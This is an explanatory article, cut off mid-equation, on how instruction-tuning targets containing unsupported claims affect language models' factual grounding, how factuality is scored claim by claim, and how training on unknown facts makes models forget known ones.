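# How instruction tuning data affects the factual grounding of language models

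## What instruction tuning does and what an answer can be grounded in

Instruction tuning turns a large language model that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers collect examples that pair an instruction with a written response, then train the model to reproduce the responses. The model also picks up habits from them, such as how much detail to give and whether to admit ignorance. The people or models that write the responses draw on their own knowledge, so the responses often state things that neither the instruction nor the trained model's knowledge supports. A model trained on them may learn to make unsupported claims too. Researchers have proposed several ways this could make a model less factual, and they disagree about which matters most.

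A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. During pretraining, which comes first, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its weights so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. This teaches the model grammar and many facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes base models, the product of pretraining, as completion machines. Given the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", a base model may well continue with a second question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is meant to make the model answer the question instead.

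### The training loss

Each training example has an instruction i and a target response, the text that the model should learn to produce. If the target consists of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training minimizes

L = − Σₖ log P(tₖ | i, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

averaged over the dataset. This is the standard form as *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) states it, and the sum runs over the tokens of the response only. If the prompt holds a document, the document sits inside i. It influences the probabilities, but the model gets no training to reproduce it.

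Every token in the sum has the same weight, whether or not it states a fact, and no term compares the response with the document, with what the base model knows, or with the world. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution that training drives the model towards, which puts probability 1 on the token in the target and 0 on every other token. Training therefore implicitly treats each token in the data as the only correct choice.

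Although the loss gives every target token equal weight, it pushes the model harder towards tokens to which the model gives a low probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities) is P − 1, where P is the probability the model currently gives that token. A token at probability 0.95 therefore gets a push of 0.05, and one at 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, about twenty times as strong. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a target can have a low probability for quite different reasons. It may contain useful information that the model lacked, an error, or just a turn of phrase that the model would not have chosen, and the loss treats all three the same way.

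*VCORE* (2025), a study of training on written-out reasoning, notes that uniform weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the population the examples come from, which makes them a natural default. But that population includes the unsupported statements made by the writers of the data. When models wrote the reasoning, *VCORE* observes, uniform weights give hallucinated tokens the same importance as sound ones.

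Developers can apply this loss through full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model, or through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then turns an input h into Wh + (α/r)BAh. Here α is a fixed scale, and r is the small inner dimension of B and A, which limits how complicated the change to W can be.

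Supervised tuning is seldom the last step. Many pipelines follow it with preference optimization, commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a model of human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Most chat models people use have been through several such stages, so a finding about supervised tuning alone may not hold unchanged for them.

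### Three kinds of support

Whether an answer is grounded depends on whether we compare it with the context, the model's parametric knowledge, or the world. The context is material in the prompt, such as a document, that the answer is supposed to use. Parametric knowledge is the facts the model can produce from its weights without any document. Comparing an answer with the world means, in practice, comparing it with the best evidence about the world. The three often agree, so they are easy to confuse.

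A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a prompt contains a two-sentence document, followed by the question of when the tower opened. The document reads: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. It opened in 1889 as the centrepiece of that year's World's Fair." The target response reads: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 324 metres tall, and 2.5 million rivets hold it together." The response makes three checkable statements, or claims. The first answers the question, and the other two add information that the question didn't call for.

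The Eiffel Tower had been 324 metres tall for years when, on 15 March 2022, a helicopter lifted a new radio antenna onto the top and brought it to 330 metres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *The Eiffel Tower grows even taller, thanks to new antenna* (2022). Suppose also that the base model is fairly small and that most of its pretraining text predates the antenna. When asked for the height, it gives 324 metres every time, but its figure for the number of rivets changes on each attempt.

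| Claim in the target | In the document? | Known to the base model? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is 324 metres tall | No | Yes | No, not since March 2022 |
| It has 2.5 million rivets | No | No | Yes |

A claim is "known" here if the base model can reliably recall it, whether or not it is true. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way and stresses that being known and being true are independent. A model can fail to recall a claim that evidence supports, or reliably recall a false one. The middle column is the hardest to fill in for a real model, because nobody can read a list of facts off the weights. Researchers have to estimate it from behaviour, for instance by asking the base model the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree.

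Fixing one kind of support can remove another. If an editor corrects the height to 330 metres, the claim becomes true but changes from known to unknown, and it is still not in the document. If the document misprinted the year as 1898 and the target copied it, the context would fully support the answer, but nothing else would. Some claims have no support of any kind. Huang and colleagues give the example of a response stating that building the tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

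Their survey sorts hallucinations into two main classes. Factuality hallucinations conflict with the world or cannot be verified against it. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction or the supplied context, or contradict the rest of the response. The outdated height belongs to the first class. How to classify the rivets depends on the prompt. If the user said to rely on the document alone, they are a fault, and otherwise they are a true remark that nobody requested. The scheme has no separate class for parametric knowledge, presumably because a reader has no reason to care whether a true statement came from the model's parametric knowledge. The distinction matters for training, since the model can match a target full of claims outside that knowledge only by learning new facts or by producing figures it cannot back up.

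The distinction shows up in real systems too. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) tested fifteen models both on answering from a supplied document and on recalling facts with no document or search tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with the document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with the document and 57.1% from memory. The two tests differ in difficulty, so little can be learned from the gap between one model's scores. But the order of the two models reverses between the tests, which a single "factuality" score would have hidden. Both models have since had successors.

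In the tower example, the model probably already gives "1889" a probability near 1 because the document is in the prompt, so that token hardly changes the weights. Neither does "324", which the model was inclined to say anyway. The rivet count, the one claim of the three for which the model has no basis at all, is improbable, so it gets the strongest correction, close to the maximum the loss allows. Because the target continues after the full stop following "1889", training also makes the model more likely to keep talking and less likely to stop once it has answered the question.

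Some researchers have tried to soften this by weighting each token by the model's own probability for it. That would reduce the training signal from the rivets but not from the height, because the model gives the wrong figure a high probability. As Xie and colleagues note, the weighting also weakens the signal from anything new that the tuning was supposed to teach. The formula shows only what the training signal is. Experiments are needed to tell whether a model trained on thousands of such examples learns these particular facts or a general tendency to add figures it cannot recall.

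### Measuring factuality claim by claim

Those experiments need a way to score long answers, and most of them use some descendant of one method. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into short statements carrying one piece of information each, and had annotators check every statement against Wikipedia. The score of a response is

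number of supported claims ÷ number of claims

and the score of a model is the average over the prompts that it answered. The reason for going below the level of the sentence is that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT, as it stood then, scored 58.3%. Checking by hand cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a language model judges the claims.

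The score is always relative to a source of evidence, which Min and colleagues explicitly include in the definition. The tower response scores two out of three against Wikipedia, which gives the current height, and one out of three against the document in the prompt. It would also score two out of three against the base model's knowledge, but a different pair of claims would be supported.

Later methods keep the same steps but change how they are carried out. *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes several of them, including SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE has a language model run web searches for each claim. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, which helps with answers that mix facts and advice. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence with an agent that groups related claims and reuses evidence it has already found.

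All of this measures precision, the share of a response's claims that are supported. The one-word response "1889" scores 100%. That seems right for a question about a date, but a one-line biography would score just as well. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore adds factual recall, the extent to which a response covers the facts that matter for the question. A simpler substitute divides the number of supported claims by a fixed number K and caps the result at 1. This is tolerable for biographies, but with K at 20, the answer "1889" gets a recall of 0.05, while a long list of true but irrelevant claims gets a recall of 1.

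The scores are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods for improving factuality and scored the results under a common set-up. When they checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. This happens because a true claim gets the same label as a false one when the search finds nothing on it. Among the claims on which two human annotators agreed, VeriScore's label was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the absolute scores are, if anything, too low.

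VeriScore also gives full credit for true claims that do not address the prompt, such as those about the rivets. Filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. These drops are upper bounds, because the filter also removed many relevant claims.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. An abstention contains no claims, so its score is zero divided by zero, and evaluators must decide how to count it. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of the average. Amatya and colleagues give any response without claims a zero. Becker and colleagues, in their version of FActScore, count a refusal as fully supported. This choice can greatly change a model's score. One model that Amatya and colleagues trained answered most general requests so briefly that the responses contained no claims to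 extract. Its precision was 0.10 with those responses counted as zero and 0.78 with them left out. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 0.97 if they received full credit.

Giving refusals full credit is reasonable because declining to write about an unfamiliar person is better than making up a biography, and leaving refusals out of the average doesn't reward that. But a model that refused every prompt would score 100%, and more cautious models gain from the rule even when their answers have improved only a little. Becker and colleagues' results for OLMo 3, an open model with public checkpoints after each training stage, show this effect. On 500 biographies, the checkpoint after supervised tuning refused 9 times and scored 34.7, while the checkpoint after DPO refused 200 times and scored 66.3. Without the refusals, the averages are roughly 34 and 44, so about two thirds of the apparent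 gain is credit for not answering.

The remaining ten points may also be partly due to which people the model declined to write about, since Min and colleagues found far lower scores for obscure people than for famous ones. But the DPO checkpoint's biographies contained more supported claims in total (5,230, up from 4,638), so it was not simply saying less.

Leaving abstentions out of a factuality score also has a weakness, because a model can score well while declining most questions. This is easiest to see in short-answer tests. In the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted, not far behind GPT-4.1 at 53.6%. But GPT-5 mini declined about two thirds of the questions, so it answered only 16.0% of the whole set correctly, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4.1. Amatya and colleagues ask that future comparisons report claim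 counts and abstention rates next to any factuality score. The OLMo figures can be broken down only because Becker and colleagues report the number of refusals and of supported claims.

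## Why target responses contain more than the prompt supports

In the tower example, the rivet count was not in the document and the user had not asked for it, so whoever wrote the response must have added it. Extra material means claims in a target response that go beyond what the prompt supplies or asks for. The writer is now often another language model, called the teacher, and the model trained on its responses is called the student. Some extra material comes from the teacher's knowledge and habits, and some from how developers prompt and grade the teacher. Human writers add extra material too, and researchers measured it in human-written data before they looked for it in teacher-written data.

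### How a teacher model writes the targets

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe an early, simple recipe in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instruction-response pairs written by people. Using pairs from this set as examples in prompts, they had text-davinci-003, a tuned model from OpenAI, write new instructions of the same kind, along with the responses. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500, and every fact in them came from text-davinci-003's weights. They then trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce the responses.

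More recent datasets mix many sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci Instruct SFT, a set of about 2.15 million prompts used to train the chat version of OLMo 3. The developers started with the data for their previous model, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes as a selection of existing instruction datasets plus examples that models generated using invented personas. They added prompts for science and for following precise instructions, and more prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Then they replaced responses by older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, and deleted any written-out reasoning while keeping the answers. Finally, they filtered the examples and tested different mixtures.

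About 200,000 of the examples teach the model to use software tools. OpenAI's models wrote these examples in full, including the user's requests and the tools' outputs. Their responses can be fully grounded in the context even though no tool produced the outputs they rely on.

### The teacher knows things that the student does not

A teacher model and a student model can have different facts to draw on, even when they are given the same prompt. For example, GPT-4.1 may well recall how many rivets are in the Eiffel Tower. If it includes that number in a target response, a student with 7 billion parameters is trained to state a figure that it cannot recall.

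Quality checks on target responses do not necessarily remove facts that the student model has not learned. For two sets of synthetic mathematics problems, the developers of OLMo 2 kept an example only if a majority of five completions agreed on the answer. This vote removes many of the teacher's errors, but a fact that the teacher has learned well and the student has not would pass unanimously. Similarly, replacing GPT-3.5's responses with GPT-4.1's presumably makes the targets true more often, but the new responses may also contain more facts that a small student has not learned.

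Becker and colleagues measured how much knowledge a set of target responses requires. They took 3,467 English examples from OASST1, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, and used GPT-5 mini to split the responses into 64,301 claims, an average of 18.5 per response. They classed 62% of the claims, or between eleven and twelve per response, as dependent on factual, procedural or structural knowledge. The other 38% were opinions, remarks about the context or general reasoning. About a fifth of the knowledge-dependent claims depended on knowledge missing from Qwen3-4B, the small base model they planned to train.

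The 62% figure shows that a writer can exceed the student's knowledge while staying on the subject, even with a short, direct answer to a hard question. It does not measure extra material, because many of those claims answer the user's question. It also does not measure error, because this audit did not check the original responses against outside evidence.

Alpaca's behaviour fits this explanation. In a blind comparison with its teacher, text-davinci-003, Taori and four other student authors preferred Alpaca's response 90 times and the teacher's 89 times, so the two looked about equally good. But Taori and colleagues found that hallucination was a common failure for Alpaca, even compared with text-davinci-003. For instance, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had stopped being true in 1974. A student model that had learned to answer like its teacher without having the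 teacher's knowledge would behave this way. This is weak evidence, though, because any small model would probably behave the same way when compared with a stronger one.

### Tuned models elaborate

Teacher models have usually been instruction-tuned themselves, and tuned models tend to say more than the question needs. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024) studied this in Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. Each model received a question with passages from Wikipedia. The questions came from three existing tests, two of which have reference answers of two or three words on average.

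Annotators read 1,200 responses and judged 961 of them correct, but 448 of those scored 0.3 or lower on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that falls with every additional word. About 61% of these 448 scored low because they were more elaborate than the reference. Some of the elaboration was harmless, such as repeating the question's words after a "yes", but other responses added new facts. When asked where the band One Direction was from, GPT-3.5 answered London and added Mullingar, a town in Ireland, which Adlakha and colleagues accept as correct although the passage did not mention it. Their other example is a response that names Ottawa as the capital of Canada and then gives its population.

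In a second study, Adlakha and colleagues gave the models a passage that contained the answer, and annotators compared 544 responses with it. The passage fully supported 85.3% of the responses, partly supported 9%, and did not support 5.7% at all. So about one response in seven contained something that was not in the passage, and in the rest the models elaborated with material they had been given. Many of the prompts used to generate training data contain no document, so a teacher model that elaborates in the same way can draw only on its weights.

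How much a model elaborates seems to depend on its tuning data. Flan-T5's data included the short reference answers from two of the three tests. Between 86% and 94% of the words in its responses also appeared in the passage, against 65% to 87% for the other three models. On the third test, which was in none of the tuning sets, Flan-T5 scored 86% and the others at most 70%. The comparison is harder to interpret because Flan-T5 also differs from the others in size and design, and because counting shared words penalizes a polite opening sentence as much as an invented fact. Still, Taori and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Alpaca, whose answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed it to the shorter outputs of text-davinci-003.

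A teacher model that usually gives full answers may also give one when it lacks the information to do so. The main problem is then the teacher's lack of knowledge rather than the student's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of generated training conversations for such answers. The audit covered responses to time-sensitive prompts and to tasks that needed live data or tools the model did not have. To avoid encouraging hallucination, the developers removed examples in which the model had guessed instead of admitting that it did not know or could not check.

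### Prompts and judges favour detail

Developers often ask for detail directly. Even Becker and colleagues did so in one of their methods for removing unsupported claims. Because filtering shortens responses, they first told the model to make its draft longer and more detailed.

Detailed responses are also more likely to survive selection. According to *Olmo 3*, language models used as judges have historically rated responses with more information as more helpful, and heuristics for building preference pairs have also favoured such responses. The GPT judge in the OLMo 3 pipeline tended to prefer longer responses. Another common method takes the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, which also favours length because larger models write more. Models trained on such pairs become wordier. The developers therefore limited the length difference between the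 two responses in each chat pair to 100 tokens. This limit applied only to preference data, so it did not shorten the supervised targets. But preference training also shapes the models that later serve as teachers, so a bias towards length can carry over into the next set of targets.

*Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an automatic auditor for image-instruction data, in which each example has a picture, an instruction and a response. Its scoring rules reward additions to the response in a way that is easy to calculate. It splits the response into descriptions of what is visible, inferences ("the room feels cozy") and outside facts ("this is a Bauhaus-style lamp"). It then gives three scores from 1 to 5, for consistency with the image, logic and factual accuracy, and ranks the examples by their average score.

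A response without any inference gets 2 for logic by default, and one without any outside fact gets 2 for factual accuracy. Jia and colleagues intended the second default to separate informative responses from uninformative ones. But take a response that describes the picture perfectly and adds nothing. Its average is

(2 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.

One correct outside fact raises the factual score to 5 and the average to 4. A seriously wrong fact caps the factual score at 2, but a response with no outside facts also gets 2, so adding a wrong fact may not lower the score. It does not lower the score for consistency with the image either, because the program removes outside facts and inferences before making that comparison. Even a plausible but unsubstantiated inference gets 3 for logic, one point more than no inference.

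It is hard to say whether this did any damage. A model trained on the 10,000 examples ranked highest averaged 70.2 on a set of benchmarks, and one trained on the whole pool of 300,000 averaged 63.8. However, Jia and colleagues had put errors into 250,000 examples in that pool to test the auditor, so almost any competent filter should have raised the score. For the same reason, their audit doesn't estimate how often such errors occur naturally.

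Judges can also be told to check whether a response is supported. The rubrics in the *Beam Model Technical Report* cover grounding in the supplied context as well as correctness and completeness. How these criteria are weighed against each other then depends on the judge. A response that says everything the document supports and nothing more is well grounded but may seem incomplete.

### The writer and the student see different things

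Image-instruction data provide the clearest case of a mismatch between what the writer saw and what the student model sees. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) describes how LLaVA-150k, an early and widely used set, was made. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the instructions and responses from image captions, without seeing the images. The student was then given the images together with GPT-4's text.

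Suppose a picture's caption reads "a kitchen with a wooden table", which leaves out most of what is in the room. A text-only model that has to write a detailed conversation about the picture from this caption will tend to add things that kitchens usually contain. If it mentions a kettle, the student model is trained to report one whether or not the picture shows it.

Audits from that period found such faults. According to Hu and colleagues, the work behind HalluciDoctor, a tool for correcting image-instruction data, found text that did not match the images. Other studies they cite found too few examples with "no" as the right answer. Models trained on these sets tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

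A later dataset, LRV-Instruction, added questions about objects that were not in the picture, but GPT-4 again chose the objects. For an indoor scene it might choose a giraffe, which the student model was unlikely to hallucinate there. Hu and colleagues compared the twenty absent objects that appeared most often in this dataset with the twenty that each of two models most often hallucinated on the same images. The overlap was 40% for one model and 20% for the other. Even in data meant to reduce hallucination, the errors a teacher model targets can differ greatly from those a student model makes.

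Text data can have a milder version of the problem. The developers of OLMo 3 deleted the reasoning from some science examples but kept the conclusions that the teacher had reached step by step. The student has to produce these conclusions at once, so it may only be able to recall or guess what the teacher worked out.

### Human-written references have the same fault

Target responses can contain unsupported details even when no teacher model is involved. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, examined XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Journalists wrote these sentences as introductions to the articles, and the dataset's makers separated each one from its article and treated it as a summary of the rest. But a journalist has no reason to repeat everything in the introduction later in the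 article. One reference summary, for instance, dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the rest of the article never gives the year.

Three annotators read 500 articles with their summaries and marked every summary word that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three marked at least one word in common. Most of the unsupported content was information from outside the article, which appeared in 73.1% of the summaries. Only 7.4% misrepresented something the article did contain.

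Maynez and colleagues also tested four models trained on these summaries and found unsupported content in 73.1% to 79.3% of their outputs. Training therefore reproduced the overall rate without clearly increasing it. The models added outside information somewhat less often than the journalists did (in 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries), but they misrepresented the article more than twice as often (in 16.9% to 19.9%).

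The bigger difference was in accuracy. Over 90% of the models' additions were wrong, whereas Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. It looks as if the models had learned that this kind of summary includes a name or a date from elsewhere, but had no way to find the right one. These models were small by later standards. The best of them, which was pretrained, got 6.6% of its additions right, compared with 2.2% for a model without pretraining.

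Hospital discharge summaries can also include things that the writer knew but the source doesn't contain. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) used the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay as the reference, and all the notes from that stay as the source. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and other medical entities in the references also appeared in the notes. In one reference, the patient was coughing frequently and received Robitussin, a cough medicine, but the matching notes mention an occasional cough and no such medicine. The writer presumably knew about the medicine from the ward.

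An automatic test classed 59% of the reference sentences as unsupported. That figure may be somewhat high, since about 15% of those sentences contained no unsupported entity and failed only because their wording differed too much from the notes.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited three dialogue datasets in which crowdworkers wrote replies with a snippet of relevant text in front of them. The crowdworkers had little incentive to stick to the snippet, which averaged only 27 words in one dataset. Some ignored it, and others drew on their own knowledge or took on an invented persona. Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each dataset and 200 from each of three models trained on that dataset. The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported by the snippet.

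| Dataset | Human writers | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplified the fault in the data. This is clear for GPT-2 on all three datasets. But each figure is based on 200 replies, so gaps of less than about nine points could easily be chance. DoHA's gaps on the first two datasets and CTRL's on the last two are that small. CTRL was specially trained to stay with the snippet, and on Wizard of Wikipedia it did much better than the human writers. But 42% of its replies there were supported by the snippet without fitting the conversation, often because CTRL had copied large parts of the snippet.

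For the human percentages, Dziri and colleagues counted every opinion, feeling and personal experience as hallucinated if the snippet did not contain it. Such remarks made up between 51% and 62% of the hallucinated content, so the share of replies with an unsupported statement of fact must be a good deal lower than the table suggests. The percentages also depended on who labelled the replies. When crowdworkers labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the share counted as hallucinated rose from 62.0% to 74.4%.

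### Which additions weaken grounding

Researchers disagree about what to call a claim that is true but unsupported. Dziri and colleagues call it a hallucination. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out financial tasks, uses the word only for a claim that the evidence the agent gathered does not support and that outside sources refute. Without the second condition, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been true. Nearly everything the summarizers of 2020 added was false, so an unsupported claim was usually an error. With recent agents, a lack of support often does not mean that a claim is false.

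The rivet count is true, but the user did not ask for it. If the user wanted an answer from the document alone, including the count weakens grounding in the context, because a reader cannot check it there, though it makes the answer no less true. Whether it weakens grounding in parametric knowledge depends on the student model. Training on the number does not harm a large model that can recall it, but it trains a small model to state something it cannot recall. The same target can therefore suit one student and not another, which is a reason to be wary of any dataset described as "factual" for all models.

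A useful definition is easier to defend than most unsupported additions. Suppose the document mentions that the tower is built of puddled iron, and the user wants a summary for children. A good target would explain that this is a kind of wrought iron, even if the document does not. A request for a summary that children can follow implicitly asks for such explanations, so it is doubtful whether this one counts as extra material. Maynez and colleagues similarly accept additions that improve a summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge, though they note that the field has no consensus on this. The definition does harm if it is wrong, if the user has ruled out outside material, or if the term is so obscure that the student model cannot define it.

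A haiku about the tower may contain no checkable statements, but writing one requires knowing the form's three lines and syllable counts. Becker and colleagues include such implicit rules in the knowledge that a target requires. The rules are not extra material, because the user asked for a haiku, and no document needs to support them. They matter only for parametric knowledge, and only if the base model has never learned the form. Even then, the comparison with the rivets seems strained, because a model can learn from examples the few rules that all haiku share, while unfamiliar facts have little in common except that the responses state them confidently.

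When a target corrects an error in the document, two kinds of grounding conflict. Suppose again that the document misprints the opening year as 1898. A target that gives 1889 is correct and agrees with what most base models can recall, but it contradicts the context. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to treat a summary that contradicted its document as not factual, so this one would have failed despite its correct date. The correction is the better answer for a user who wants to know when the tower opened, but it is a mistake for one who wants to know what the document states.

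A target can serve both users if it gives the document's date and then explains that the tower actually opened in 1889. Silently correcting the date is riskier because the reader will assume that it came from the document. A student model trained on many such targets may also learn to replace what the document says with information memorized earlier, even when that information is wrong.

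## How learning new facts damages facts the model already had

When training corrects a model's guess about the rivets, it changes weights that the model also uses to recall other things, so the model can lose one fact while learning another. This loss is called factual forgetting, and it means that the tuned model gets a question wrong that the base model could answer. The lost facts don't have to appear in the tuning data.

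Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the experiment that later studies of this effect build on. They first tested what the base model knew by asking it each question many times, with a different handful of solved examples in the prompt each time, and then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | How the base model answers |
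|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its top answer is correct with every prompt |
| MaybeKnown | Its top answer is correct with some prompts |
| WeaklyKnown | Its top answer is never correct, but random sampling sometimes produces the correct one |
| Unknown | It never produces the correct answer |

For the model in the tower example, the opening year would be HighlyKnown. The rivet count would be Unknown, or WeaklyKnown if one of the model's changing guesses happened to be right.

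Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model to answer questions without a document, and varied the share of Unknown questions in the training data. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others, and they did little harm until it had learned them. As it learned more of them, its errors on test questions rose roughly linearly. Stopping training early or removing the Unknown examples avoided most of the damage. The model also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the tuning data. All these results came from a single model.

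### What the model loses

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment with other models. They used EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and held out a separate group of HighlyKnown facts. The facts are isolated, so learning one should not help with another. Accuracy on the known training facts shows whether the model has learned the question format, accuracy on the unknown ones shows whether it has learned new facts, and accuracy on the held-out ones shows whether it has kept old facts.

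Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a base model, learned the format within one or two passes through the data, and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. The fall stopped once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy ended at 95.8%. For two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, held-out accuracy ended 11 to 12 points lower when the training data included the unknown facts.

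Accuracy fell more on facts the base model knew less firmly. In the small model, it fell from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The base model got about 16% of them right, the model trained on the mixture about 14%, and the model trained on known facts alone only 4% to 5%. Training only on facts a model knows well may therefore reduce its accuracy on facts it barely knows, though few facts were in this category.

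In this work, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly, so the definition excludes facts invented about unfamiliar subjects. In the tower example, the test would show whether training on the rivet count made the model forget the year 1889, but not whether the model now makes up rivet counts for other towers.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more tightly by inventing the people in the questions. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They used further pretraining to teach the model about some of these people but not others. They then tuned it on all four attributes, using unknown people for one attribute. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model had known. Accuracy on the other attributes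 and on real-world questions also fell.

In a second test, they replaced only some of the known examples for one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy declined gradually until the unknown examples dominated, but when they also removed the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. The overall share of unknown claims is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a dataset will do. In a dataset like the one Becker and colleagues audited, unknown claims may do more damage if they make up all the claims on one topic than if they are spread evenly.

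### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the lost answers. The first is habit. Every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. The second is limited capacity, with new facts taking up room that old ones needed. The third is interference, in which an update for one subject also changes the answers for subjects that the model represents similarly.

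To test whether habit or capacity explains the damage, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. If habit alone explained the damage, both kinds of name should cause the same amount. If capacity alone explained it, the damage should grow with the number of facts for both kinds of name.

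The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Training on a million facts lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points when the places had name-like names, and by no more than 4 points when they had identifiers instead. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the place's name and hardly at all on the answer.

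Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens in the name-like ones with pieces of identifiers. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's representation of each kind resembled those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The drops are for 10,000 new facts.

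| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that limited capacity isn't the cause here. The identifiers needed at least as much room as the names, and the model stored a million of them almost without loss. A rough calculation supports this. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers take under 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so this model could hold at least 3 billion bits. Even if telling the places apart takes several times as many bits as the answers, the new facts would fill only a small part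 of that capacity.

Capacity can still matter in other models. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which brought it close to the limit of its capacity. It could then improve on Spanish only by getting worse at English, even when they penalized changes to its earlier predictions. With the same penalty, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved on Spanish without getting worse at English.

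The evidence against a habit of guessing is weaker, because a model could learn to guess only when a subject resembles those it was trained to guess about. Questions about real cities resemble questions about Bergadena more than they resemble questions about an identifier, so such a habit would also produce the graded results. The experiment does rule out a general habit of answering carelessly regardless of the subject's name.

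### How one new fact changes an old answer

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix W. Each subject x has a vector k(x), its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u(y). The matrix adds up one product for every stored fact, and the model's score for an answer comes from multiplying the matrix by both vectors:

W = Σₓ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ

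s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

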